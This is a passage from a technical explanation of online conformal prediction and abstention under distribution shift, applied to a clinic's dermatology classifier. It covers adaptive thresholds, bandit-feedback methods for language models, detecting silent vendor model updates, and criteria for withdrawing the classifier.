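Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so a method could miss 20% of the time in one year and never in the next and still average 10%, if both years have the same number of cases. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of twelve stocks and report that it worked well on all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed rule failed.

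A larger step adapts faster but makes the rule less stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that constant steps keep the rule fluctuating even when the data never change. Over 10,000 cases, the observed miss rate of a rule set perfectly to 10% would still differ from 10% by about 0.3 points by chance, and this difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of cases. They prove that a method can guarantee that its long-run rate approaches the target at that speed while keeping its accuracy on stable data at the same order of magnitude. Guaranteeing a faster approach reduces accuracy because the method must keep making its sets too large or too small to compensate for chance.

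Other variants address the slow response. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds that cover shorter periods and don't require knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it uses past predictions and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

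All of these updates require feedback after each case on whether the set contained the right answer. A similar rule for rejection would raise the threshold after accepting a wrong diagnosis, lower it slightly after accepting a correct one, and leave it unchanged after a rejection. If the threshold rose above every score, the rule would accept nothing, and there would be no feedback to lower the threshold again.

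*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) deals with this for language models that get a thumbs up or down on each answer. The method keeps a weight for each of many candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those with high weights. If the model answers with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have released the same answer, so the method uses the user's reaction to update all of them. If the model abstains, the method learns only about thresholds that would also have abstained. Over $T$ questions, the excess of selective risk over the target shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chooses the questions. Lee and colleagues report that, in experiments on question answering and dialogue, the method kept risk under control while answering a competitive share of questions.

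Getting feedback on only some decisions also distorts the record the method learns from. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that sees labels only after making a prediction. Its choices then determine which labelled cases enter its history, so past cases no longer resemble a random draw. The paper's algorithm avoids this by storing every input without its label and using labels only after mistakes. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), earlier conformal methods for partial feedback still assumed independent draws from one fixed population.

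Unlike the language model, the clinic gets its labels from rejected cases and audits, and a biopsy result may take weeks. A clinic with 100 audited diagnoses a month would do better to reset its threshold periodically, because online updating is better suited to a busy service with quick feedback.

### Silent updates by the provider

A vendor may replace the model behind its interface without telling anyone. The clinic's guarantee applies to the old model, and an update can change the scores, how they rank cases, or the diagnoses. The clinic could not easily tell from ordinary traffic whether the model or the patients had changed.

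The clinic can check for changes in the vendor's system by sending the same stored photographs every week and comparing the answers with the saved ones. Because the photographs stay the same, any difference beyond rounding comes from the vendor's system. If an update changes the diagnosis on 1% of photographs at random, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed diagnosis. Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing diagnoses, because a retrained network will rarely reproduce the old scores to several decimal places. A language model that samples its answers at random will vary from week to week even without an update, so the clinic would have to send each input several times and compare the distributions of answers.

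After an update, the clinic should stop relying on the old threshold and run its whole labelled calibration set through the new model. This needs no new labels, provided the photographs still represent current patients. If the scores have shifted but kept their order, a new threshold is enough. If the order has changed, the clinic should also compare confidence scores again.

The vendor might keep the photographs it receives and train the next version on them. The new model would then do better on the calibration set than on new patients. A contract can forbid this and require version numbers and advance notice of updates. The clinic can also hold back some labelled photographs and send them only after an update.

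### When to withdraw the classifier

Lowering coverage is not always a sufficient response. In theoretical work on arbitrary shifts, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee has to rest on assumptions about the shift or allow the system not to commit to an answer everywhere. Some of the methods it reviews can reject an entire new dataset instead of individual inputs. For the clinic, the equivalent is to send every photograph to the dermatologist. It should do so in any of the following situations:

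- Fresh labels show that no threshold meets the target error rate, and neither a different score nor a refitted error predictor changes that.
- The photographs have clearly changed, for example because of a new camera, and the clinic has no labels for the new kind yet.
- The data or the vendor's model change faster than the clinic can collect enough labels to certify a new threshold.
- The remaining coverage no longer justifies the checking. If only 100 of 1,000 photographs a month pass the threshold, an audit of 100 reviews every one of them and saves the dermatologist no work.

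If the problem affects only one group of patients or one predicted diagnosis, the clinic can stop using the classifier for just those cases, as long as it can identify them reliably.

A withdrawn classifier can keep running in the background without anyone acting on its answers. The dermatologist then diagnoses every photograph, including those the rule would have accepted, so the clinic can test a new threshold on an unselected set of labels. At 1,000 photographs a month, a few weeks would often be enough to decide whether to bring the classifier back.
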